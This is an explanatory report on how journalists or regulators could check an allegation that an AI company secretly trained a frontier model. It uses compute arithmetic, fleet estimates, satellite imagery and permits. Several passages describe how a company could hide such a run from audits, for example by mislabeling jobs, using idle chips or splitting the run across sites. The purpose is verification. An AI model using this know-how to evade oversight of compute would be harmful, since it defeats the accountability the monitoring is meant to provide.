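# Physical and commercial evidence of a secret frontier AI training run

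## What would outsiders be trying to confirm?

A frontier AI training run is the computation a company runs to produce one of the most capable AI models of its day. It occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months and leaves traces outside the company, such as buildings, power lines, chip orders, contracts and job advertisements. People with no access to the company's computers can study those traces to try to work out whether a run took place.

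Outsiders would have most reason to try to confirm a secret training run after an accusation. Suppose an employee of a large AI company tells a journalist that its leaders have trained a powerful new model without telling the public, the regulator or most of the staff. The employee has no copy of the model, nobody outside the company can send it a question, and the company will not discuss it. The journalist, and anyone else who takes the story seriously, has to decide what would need to be true for the accusation to be correct, and which parts of it outsiders could check.

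### Training, inference and the machines that do both

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets or substantially changes those weights.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model works through huge quantities of text and other data and learns to predict what comes next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over a large sample of text. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, so a lower loss means better prediction.

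Post-training comes next and is now largely reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task such as a programming problem, an automatic checker or another model scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests, whether from paying customers or the company's own engineers, and it doesn't change the weights.

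The phrase "trained a new model" can therefore describe quite different events. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, reports Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Their pretraining losses are almost identical, at about 0.904. On Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. A company can make a much stronger model without improving the pretrained model it builds on, and an outsider who looks only for a giant new pretraining run could miss it.

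Training and inference use the same general kind of hardware, AI chips that perform enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. No single chip can train a frontier model in a reasonable time, so the developer divides the work among many chips and links them with very fast connections so they can keep exchanging results. The chips are housed in a data center, which supplies electricity and cooling. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, puts the requirement at hundreds or thousands of chips running for weeks or months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only jobs that use thousands of chips for multiple months.

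A few units connect the computation to things an outsider might measure. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the usual measure of a training run is its total number of FLOP. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, which at its peak performs about 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. Real jobs never reach the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a job achieves in practice. Together these give

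total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × running time in seconds.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that appears in American law, takes about 19.5 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents at 30 percent utilization, and a little over six months on 10,000. An investigator therefore cannot tell from a FLOP total alone whether to look for a huge site that was busy for three weeks or a much smaller one that was busy for half a year.

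IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overhead. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of a data center's total power to its IT power. If each of those 100,000 chips, with its share of the surrounding servers and network, drew 1.4 kilowatts, IT power would be 140 megawatts. At a PUE of 1.2, the whole site would draw 168 megawatts. A utility meter records the site's total power, so anyone estimating the number of chips has to divide that total by the PUE and then by the power per chip.

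### Unreleased models are ordinary

Leading developers routinely have powerful models that the public has never seen, even though the existence of such a model is part of what makes the employee's story sound damning.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published the pretraining losses of its models going back to 2023. The last three points on its chart are unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, their losses were 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225, against 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. Kaplan confirmed that the internal model with the lowest loss is the most capable one Anthropic uses in-house.

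OpenAI had done something similar two weeks earlier, when Pachocki (2026) released the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation group METR, reproduced the figures and showed an unreleased internal model as a hollow square beside the released ones. The unreleased model's loss was 0.732, below the 0.761 of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so its numbers are not comparable with Anthropic's. Pachocki acknowledged that publication gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. That is an ordinary commercial reason not to publish, and Kaplan remarks that labs rarely share such data.

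An allegation that a company holds a model stronger than anything it sells can be true and still describe normal business. Going by the charts, an Anthropic employee who said this about the company in October 2026 would have been right. Its September internal model scored 181.8, while Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, scored 177.4.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) described an unreleased "Model 2", more capable than the public Claude Mythos 5. In Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models" that it does not intend to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers were using Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data.

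Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had revealed a good deal that it did not have to. He also noted that the company's report, published on August 14, covered events only up to July 15. Even a company that reports regularly will have models too recent for its last report, so a gap of that kind is poor evidence of concealment.

The claim that a company has a secret model is too vague to be worth confirming. To make a usable allegation, outsiders have to specify what the company is hiding, from whom, and which statement the secrecy contradicts or which duty it breaches.

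A developer might be hiding a new pretraining run, a long stretch of reinforcement learning on a model already in use, or only how capable the resulting model is. The traces visible to outsiders are mainly evidence of computation and provide hardly any evidence of capability.

Who the secret is kept from matters as much. The public learned of Model 2 in August, but the staff had already been working with it. The employee in the example makes a more unusual claim, that the secret is kept from most of the staff too. The company would then lose much of an internal model's value, which comes from letting its engineers use it. Fewer people would also be able to confirm the story.

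As for duties, 机器之心 notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify frontier models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, so a run can be important and secret and still fall below the threshold. A specific public promise may be a better standard. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Pretraining that model during those weeks would break the promise, but post-training an existing model would not, however large the job, so an investigator would need evidence that distinguishes the two.

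### Where a run could hide

Baker and colleagues wrote for governments that might one day need to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. They split the search for undeclared computing into accounting for the use of every known AI data center and confirming that there are no hidden ones. The same split works for a single company, with one addition for rented machines.

An **undeclared site** is a data center whose existence or purpose is hidden. The company might build it through a shell company, or describe it to local officials as an ordinary warehouse. This is the hardest case to conceal, because large numbers of chips need a building, a grid connection and a supplier.

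**Undeclared use** is a secret training run at a publicly known data center. The company runs many kinds of work there, and its leaders assign some of the existing chips to a project with a bland code name, so no new building goes up and no new chips arrive. Shavit pointed out that even at a known facility, an observer cannot easily distinguish training a model for social benefit from training one for crime, since both need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. From outside, a secret run is at least as hard to tell from an announced one.

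The company could also **rent capacity through another company**. A cloud provider, a partner or a subsidiary holds the lease and the chips, so the AI company's name appears on neither the building nor the permit. The provider will normally know who pays and how many chips they use, but may well not know what the chips are computing.

For a large developer, undeclared use seems by far the most likely of these. It requires no extra construction or cooperative landlord, and the people who must keep the secret already work for the company. Unfortunately, outside evidence is also weakest in this case.

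### From a building to a particular run

To confirm the employee's account in full, outsiders would have to establish four claims, each harder than the one before:

1. The computing capacity exists.
2. The company uses it.
3. The company used it for training.
4. The company used it for the particular run alleged.

Each claim presupposes those above it, so none can be more probable than its predecessor. Confidence in the existence of a data center sets a ceiling on confidence in the secret run. It does not set a floor. How much of the list is still in doubt at the outset depends on where the run is supposed to have happened:

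| | Capacity exists | Company uses it | Used for training | Used for the alleged run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared site | In doubt | In doubt | In doubt | In doubt |
| Undeclared use of a known site | Public | Public | Often public in general terms | In doubt |
| Capacity rented through another company | Often public, under the other company's name | In doubt | In doubt | In doubt |

The middle row is difficult because a well-known AI developer openly says that it has data centers, uses them, and trains models in them. An investigator can spend months proving these first three claims and learn only what the company would have confirmed if asked.

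A photograph taken from a public road might show a long, windowless building with rows of cooling units on the roof and a new electrical substation beside it. The photograph would be decent evidence that the site has large computing capacity. If the company had denied having any such site, it would also be very good evidence that the denial was false. But it would have no bearing on whether a particular secret training run took place, because the building would look the same whether the chips inside were being used to answer customers' questions, train a model the company had announced, or train the one it is alleged to be hiding.

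This picture, like every other signal an outsider might collect, has to be judged by what else could explain it and who may obtain it. A rise in electricity use might mean a training run, but it might equally mean more customers, a new tenant or newly installed chips. A signal is useful only to the extent that it rules out such alternatives. In most places anyone may photograph a building from the road, but minute-by-minute power readings normally belong to the utility and its customer, and cloud contracts to the parties who signed them.

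Evidence that does well on one of the two tests often does badly on the other. Baker and colleagues rank satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to their main methods, which include security features inside chips, sensors attached to chips, whistleblower programs and interviews with staff. Most of these main methods depend on access that a government might negotiate but a journalist cannot demand. In the employee's case, the outsiders start with a whistleblower, whose account has to be assessed separately, and most of what they can add comes from satellite images and open-source information. The log of the software that assigns jobs to chips would probably come closest to settling the matter, since it lists the project's name, the number of chips and the dates. But the company keeps that log on its own systems, and an employee who copied it could be breaking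 their contract or the law.

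## How large is a training run beside everything else the company computes?

A secret training run at a known data center is hard to see from outside mainly because it is small compared with the other work done there. A leading AI company operates a million or more chips, and a run that the law would treat as very large might need 100,000 of them for two weeks. From such figures we can roughly estimate the run's share of the company's computing, which helps us judge whether the lack of a public record is surprising.

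### From a FLOP total to days, megawatts and gigawatt-hours

The formula for total FLOP can be turned round to give the running time:

duration = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilization).

At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents would take 14.6 days. Together the chips would perform 100,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 7.9 × 10^19, useful operations a second, and so finish in 1.26 million seconds. Outsiders rarely know the utilization, and the estimate changes considerably with it. The 30 percent used earlier gave 19.5 days, and 50 percent would give 11.7.

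Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chips represent numbers. The H100-equivalent counts 8-bit operations, but developers also train models in 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about half as fast. A run of 10^26 16-bit operations would take about 29 days on the same chips and use twice the energy of a run with as many 8-bit operations. If a FLOP total doesn't specify the number format, estimates of the run's time and energy are therefore uncertain by a factor of two, and unknown utilization adds further uncertainty.

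To convert a chip count into electricity use, an outsider needs the power per chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the methods paper for the research organization's estimates of AI computing, gives an IT power of 1,453 watts for each H100, including its share of the server and network. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so it uses about 826 watts per H100-equivalent. The example run would draw about 145 megawatts on H100s and about 83 megawatts on GB200s. Over 14.6 days, it would use 51 gigawatt-hours on H100s or 29 on GB200s.

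These figures are for equipment drawing its maximum power, so actual consumption would be somewhat lower. Cooling and other overhead add to the total, and at a PUE of 1.2 the whole site would use 61 or 35 gigawatt-hours.

| Total FLOP | H100-equivalents | Duration | IT power (H100s / GB200s) | IT energy (H100s / GB200s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 25,000 | 58 days | 36 / 21 MW | 51 / 29 GWh |
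| 10^26 | 100,000 | 15 days | 145 / 83 MW | 51 / 29 GWh |
| 10^27 | 100,000 | 146 days | 145 / 83 MW | 510 / 290 GWh |
| 10^27 | 1,000,000 | 15 days | 1,450 / 830 MW | 510 / 290 GWh |

Every row assumes 8-bit operations and 40 percent utilization. For a given chip, the energy depends only on the FLOP total, but the company can choose how to spread it over time. It can run the smaller job on 25,000 chips for two months and never draw more than 36 megawatts. Slowing the run to hide it would put the company at a disadvantage in a competitive industry, though perhaps a bearable one.

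### The run as a share of the fleet

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate is based mainly on OpenAI's disclosed power capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* explains that such estimates cover research, training and inference together, so they are the right totals to compare a single run with.

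The example run would use 100,000 chips, or 5.7 percent of OpenAI's fleet, for two weeks. If OpenAI used every chip it has, the run would take about 20 hours. No company would do this, because its products would go offline and its chips are spread across many sites, but this whole-fleet time is a convenient way to compare companies of different sizes.

| Developer, end of 2025 | Estimated fleet (H100-equivalents) | Share taken by 100,000 | Whole-fleet time for 10^26 FLOP | Whole-fleet time for 10^27 FLOP |
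|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 5.7% | 20 hours | 8.4 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 6.3% | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 8.4% | 29 hours | 12.3 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 10.0% | 35 hours | 14.7 days |

The fleet sizes are Epoch AI's central estimates. Those for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because both labs belong to companies that also use AI chips for advertising and recommendations, so Epoch AI had to guess what share each lab uses.

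Estimates of a company's whole fleet are far too imprecise for an investigator to find a hidden run by subtracting the known uses. The interval for OpenAI's fleet is 940,000 H100-equivalents wide, more than nine times the size of the cluster. Epoch AI also made a second estimate, 1.64 million, from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and described the two results as virtually identical. They are close by the standards of the field, but they differ by 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the entire run. Even OpenAI's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 appears to be rounded to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, and an 83-megawatt job would fit within the rounding.

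Two years earlier, the same run would have been hard to miss. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A run drawing 145 megawatts would have taken nearly three-quarters of that capacity in 2023, about a quarter in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Anthropic had an estimated 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and the run would have needed almost half of them.

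Fleets have kept growing in 2026, and spending is the best available guide to how fast. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. He estimates that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. If an H100-equivalent costs about $1.50 an hour, in line with long-term rental prices in 2025, $10 billion pays for about 3 million of them for a quarter. Extending Epoch AI's end-2025 figure at fourfold growth a year gives 2.8 million by mid-August, so the two estimates roughly agree. The same extrapolation for OpenAI, at threefold growth, gives about 3.5 million.

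The example run would use about 3 percent of either company's fleet, equivalent to running the whole fleet for 10 to 12 hours. These estimates are rough because some of the money goes on things other than chips, and prices may have changed.

If the developer rented capacity through another company, the training run would have to be distinguished from an even larger amount of other computing. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 1 percent of that total. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

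### Where the rest of the computing goes

Some of the remaining 94 or 97 percent goes to research and development rather than to answering customers. AI companies use a large part of their computing for this work, and the final training run that produces a released model is only one item in it. Researchers also run experiments, often small training runs that test a new method or data set. They generate and filter training data, evaluate models, and start runs that they later abandon.

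According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, about half of its total compute spending and enough for some 900,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic seems to devote an even larger share to research and development. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development. The company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers.

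The example run uses 35 million H100-equivalent hours. At the $1.30 to $1.60 an hour that Epoch AI derives from a survey of rental prices in August 2025, it would cost between $46 million and $56 million, less than 1 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute for the year. Twenty such runs would cost about $1 billion, or an eighth of that spending. We can't infer from this what share final training runs actually take, since some are much larger and the companies don't publish the split. But a company could pay for a 10^26 FLOP run out of its ordinary research budget, without extra funding.

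Anthropic has come closest to publishing a breakdown. In September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed that AI companies measure three things, including how they allocate compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives the results for the week of July 13 to 20. Safety work took about 6 percent of the computing that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development, and research and development driven by AI took about 12 percent.

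Neither category separates final training runs from experiments, so the figures can't show whether a particular run happened, but they do indicate scale. If half of a fleet of 3 million H100-equivalents does research, and safety work takes 6 percent of that half, then safety work would use 90,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly as many chips as the whistleblower alleges the run used, and safety is one of the smaller categories. Somebody could disguise the run just by recording it under a category of about that size.

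In the same publication, Anthropic described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). This is plausible for someone with access to the company's records, but much less true for an outsider with only an estimate of its total compute. Anthropic says it plans to bring in independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

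A single run could be hard to isolate even with inside access. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job with its owner, chip type, running time, code and data, sort the jobs into categories, and publish each category's share for an outside auditor to verify. They consider the basic method too weak against a company that is trying to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of total computing, the error for a company of OpenAI's size at the end of 2025 would be about 104,000 H100-equivalents, again roughly the size of one run. However, the scheme is designed to verify overall shares, and an auditor reading individual log entries might well spot an unexplained job of this size.

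Dean and Larsen count one part of reinforcement learning, producing the many attempts to be scored, as internal inference. It is the same kind of computation as answering customers. A company using their definitions could truthfully report much of a post-training run under "inference". If the allegation concerns months of reinforcement learning on an existing model, a public split between training and inference will help little unless it comes with definitions.

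A secret run could also be hidden on idle chips, so they are another place to look. They include spares, chips down for repair, and chips that have arrived but not yet started work. Dean and Larsen put idle capacity at 7 percent in an invented example, and 7 percent of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet would be about 122,000 H100-equivalents. A job could start on that many chips without taking any from customers or other researchers.

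### How good are outside estimates of training compute?

So far the size of the run has been an assumption. For actual models, outsiders have had to estimate the size of training runs from indirect clues, and in December 2026 they learned that their estimates had been rather poor, at least for one company.

On December 4, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, made the same point that day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his explanation that recent gains have come in large part from better algorithms as well as more computing. He acknowledged that publishing the information would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. He also said that the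 company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their data. If it does, it would be a mistake to apply the figure to OpenAI or Google.

It matters whether the figure covers only pretraining, because a company could keep pretraining small and use a lot of compute afterwards. McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

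But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and the exceptions may be the models people care about. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He took it to mean that some of the other Opus models used less. The statement also covers only models that Anthropic had released, so it puts no limit on an unreleased model, which an allegation of a secret run would concern.

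Nesov revised his own numbers in the same reply. He had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 series with 3 × 10^26 eight-bit operations, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. To fit the disclosure, he considered a total four times smaller, and he now thinks Anthropic probably trained in 16-bit arithmetic on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. The hardware estimate falls only by half because each chip performs half as many operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. He also cut his guess for the number of weights the model uses at each step from 650 billion to 450 billion.

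Nesov made this estimate carefully, for a model that anyone could pay to use. He inferred what the model cost to run from its known prices and a plausible profit, and he still had to change the FLOP total by a factor of four. A secret model has no prices or customers, so outsiders can't make the same inference. If an insider alleges that the company used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, they can't independently tell whether the real figure is a quarter of that.

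The revised estimate also makes the run much harder to find. At 40 percent utilization, 25,000 H100s would need about three months to finish a job of that size. Their IT power would be 36 megawatts, and they would have made up about 2 percent of the fleet that Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic at the end of 2025.

### Which runs would still stand out?

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale to compare models across several years, and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP this year would take 1.7 × 10^25 next year. The developer could then complete the run in the same 15 days on about 17,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 24 megawatts on H100s or 14 on GB200s. If its fleet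 had tripled by then, the run's share of the fleet would fall eighteenfold, from 5.7 percent to about 0.3 percent.

That figure is for matching last year's model. Companies have usually used the saved compute to build a better one instead. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, from 2024, found that training compute for frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth had continued, frontier runs would have grown roughly as fast as the fleets, and their share of the fleets' computing would not have shrunk much. Anthropic's disclosure is evidence that this growth has not continued for some frontier models.

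Kaplan expects the separation to go further. 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit the pace of its internal research. The developer would still want all the computing it could get for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. From outside, it would look as busy as ever, but its computing would consist of thousands of moderate-sized jobs.

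The research that produces these savings needn't be conspicuous either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. The leading companies' total computing capacity is growing faster than that, so the typical experiment is also becoming a smaller share of it.

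How much this matters depends on who is hiding the run. backslashN worried that the disclosure was very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov answered that this depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, he reasoned, and newer methods cut that by a factor of three, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to reproduce it. That remains a serious obstacle for a group that would have to acquire tens of thousands of chips without anyone noticing, but not for the suspect here, a company that already has a million or more.

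Some runs would still be too large to hide among the company's other computing. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next major pretraining run, which it has postponed, will need about 1.5 × 10^27 sixteen-bit operations. On 500,000 H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilization, this would take about 88 days and draw between 410 and 730 megawatts, depending on the chips. It would occupy a sixth of a 3-million-chip fleet for a quarter of a year. To make room, the company would have to add capacity, displace much of its own research or ration its customers. People inside and outside the company would notice any of these, even if they didn't know the reason. A run of 10^28 eight-bit operations would have occupied OpenAI's entire end-2025 fleet for 84 days, so an allegation that OpenAI secretly did a run that large at that time could be dismissed on arithmetic alone.

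A much smaller run can stand out at a smaller company. A developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents in total would have to devote all of them to the example run for two weeks, making its service unavailable to any customers. The first step in assessing an allegation is therefore to establish what share of the company's fleet at the time the alleged run would have used. At 2 or 3 percent, one would expect no visible disturbance whether or not the run took place, but at 30 percent the lack of one counts against the allegation.

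### Splitting a run across several sites

A company can also divide one run among several data centers. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains a full copy of the model on a different portion of the data. At regular intervals, the sites exchange and combine their adjustments to keep the copies identical. The total number of operations hardly changes, but the chips may spend more time waiting for data from other sites, which lowers utilization and lengthens the run.

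A company has little need to split a run of 10^26 FLOP across several sites. Epoch AI estimates that a single campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic under the name Project Rainier, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The example run would have used just over a fifth of them. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Still, spreading the run over five sites would cut its power draw at each to 29 megawatts on H100s or 17 on GB200s, a very small load for a large campus.

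Splitting makes more difference to a run too large for any one place. Suppose a run needed 10 gigawatts, more than five times the power that OpenAI had for all purposes at the end of 2025. At a single site it would be unmistakable. Divided equally among 20 sites, it would draw 500 megawatts at each, less than the 600-plus megawatts that Epoch AI attributes to the Indiana campus, and each site would look like an ordinary large data center. The total would still be 10 gigawatts, so an observer who counted all 20 sites would know that a very large run was possible. To show that it was a single run, the observer would need evidence that the sites were working together, such as the fiber links that carry the adjustments between them, though cloud companies already connect their data centers with such links for ordinary business.

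## What can satellite images and building permits establish?

Outsiders who want to count a company's data centers, or check whether one was big enough for an alleged run, have to find and measure the buildings without going in. Epoch AI's *Methodology* is probably the fullest public guide to doing this. It explains how the organization compiles its database of large AI data centers, which Epoch AI reports covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power in late 2026.

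### Finding a site and recognizing it

Epoch AI's researchers usually start their search for a data center by reading company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases until they have a rough location, then look at satellite images of the area. They learned from the New York Times, for example, that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. Knowing that some were in Madison County, they scanned images of the county and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land with buildings on it. The buildings matched the design of an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. The researchers also find sites by accident, as when they were looking in a business park for part of Meta's Prometheus data center and came across buildings belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

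From above, a data center can look much like a warehouse or a factory. Three features together distinguish it:

- **Cooling equipment.** AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling units usually extend outside the building. They appear as rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or along the walls.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel engines in long containers, lined up in a row beside the building.
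- **A substation.** In the United States this looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables. In China it is often inside a building of its own, with cables coming out.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's database, is more pessimistic. It argues that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because many of the buildings are too generic to pick out. The Mississippi search fits this view because it began with the name of a county. An investigator looking for an undeclared site would probably need a similar hint, which an insider may be able to give.

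### Dating the construction

A series of images shows when a company cleared the land, put on the roofs and finished the outside of the buildings. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with ten-meter pixels, which are enough to show cleared land and large roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. A newspaper could afford that for a few sites but perhaps not for a nationwide search.

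The date the chips started work is harder to establish than the date the roof was finished. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for a Google site in Nebraska, lists the first building as operational from April 8, 2024, six months after the roof was complete and five months after the surrounding equipment looked complete. That date is a reasonable inference, but it could easily be wrong by a month or two, which is longer than the roughly two weeks the example run would last.

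Dated satellite images can expose a false statement. In April 2025, Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows that the builders hadn't finished laying the foundations. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August, although it allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna's earlier announcement that work had begun by October 15, 2024 matched an image from the previous day.

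### What permits add

Builders need permission from local authorities, and many American local governments put the documents online. The most useful is usually the air-quality permit, which a data center normally needs if it has diesel backup generators, because they pollute when they run. The permit lists the number of generators and how much power each can supply.

Companies often install enough backup generators to run the whole site at its peak, in which case the generators' combined capacity is a good estimate of the site's maximum power. But some install much less, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. An investigator who assumed full backup would underestimate the maximum power of these sites.

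Permit applications can also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings, and the facility's address and owner. Tax agreements are another source, because a local government that offers a developer lower taxes for building there signs a contract that may be public, as happened with the Goodnight data center built by Crusoe.

A building permit describes what a company plans, sometimes years ahead, and the company may later change the plan. A satellite image shows what it has built so far. If a permit allows for four buildings and the latest image shows two, the site probably has half its planned capacity.

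### From cooling fans to chips

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment has to remove that heat. Epoch AI therefore estimates the power of a site from the size and number of its cooling units. Its researchers collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and measured how cooling capacity varies with features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans. They then use two formulas:

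IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE.

The cooling equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies, so its capacity is somewhat larger than the IT power. The cooling overhead accounts for this difference. Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity, which is usually a little higher than the annual average because cooling needs more electricity in hot weather. Unless they have better evidence, the researchers use a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

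A further formula converts IT power into a number of chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead).

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking in the same server, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For Nvidia's GB200, the two overheads together multiply the power of the chip alone by 1.74. If the researchers don't know which chips the building contains, they infer the type from what the company was buying about three months before the building opened.

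A permit document for one building at Google's Omaha site provides a check on the cooling estimate. An image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, the model calculates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. The permit document lists the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion treats three gallons a minute as one "cooling tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat. The listed capacity is therefore 48,160 tons, or 211.7 megawatts, which is within 1 percent of the estimate from the image.

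This is impressive, but it only tests the step from fans to cooling capacity, not the later steps to IT power and chips. It also doesn't measure how much heat the towers were removing on any particular day.

Epoch AI compared six sources for the power capacity of Stargate Abilene, a Texas data center that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. The sources included direct reports and estimates based on cooling and chip models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and the researchers judged 147 the most trustworthy. At a peak PUE of 1.4, this leaves 105 megawatts of IT power. If the building contains GB200s, it holds roughly 50,000 of them, equivalent to about 127,000 H100s.

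The same calculation gives 120,000 H100-equivalents for the lowest of the six sources and 164,000 for the highest. By any of these figures, a single building could hold the 100,000 H100-equivalents of the example run. Epoch AI estimates that the entire site has about 1.02 million, so the run would need about a tenth of it.

### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates that a site has 500 megawatts of IT power, the true figure should therefore be between about 360 and 700 megawatts in four cases out of five. The example run would draw 83 megawatts on GB200s, much less than the uncertainty in that estimate.

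In principle the error could be larger, because a cooling unit's capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. The researchers haven't seen errors that big in practice. In two cases they obtained the true cooling capacity, and their estimates were almost exactly right. Where they had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of it. These comparisons make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the researchers initially found larger errors and then adjusted the model using the same reference data.

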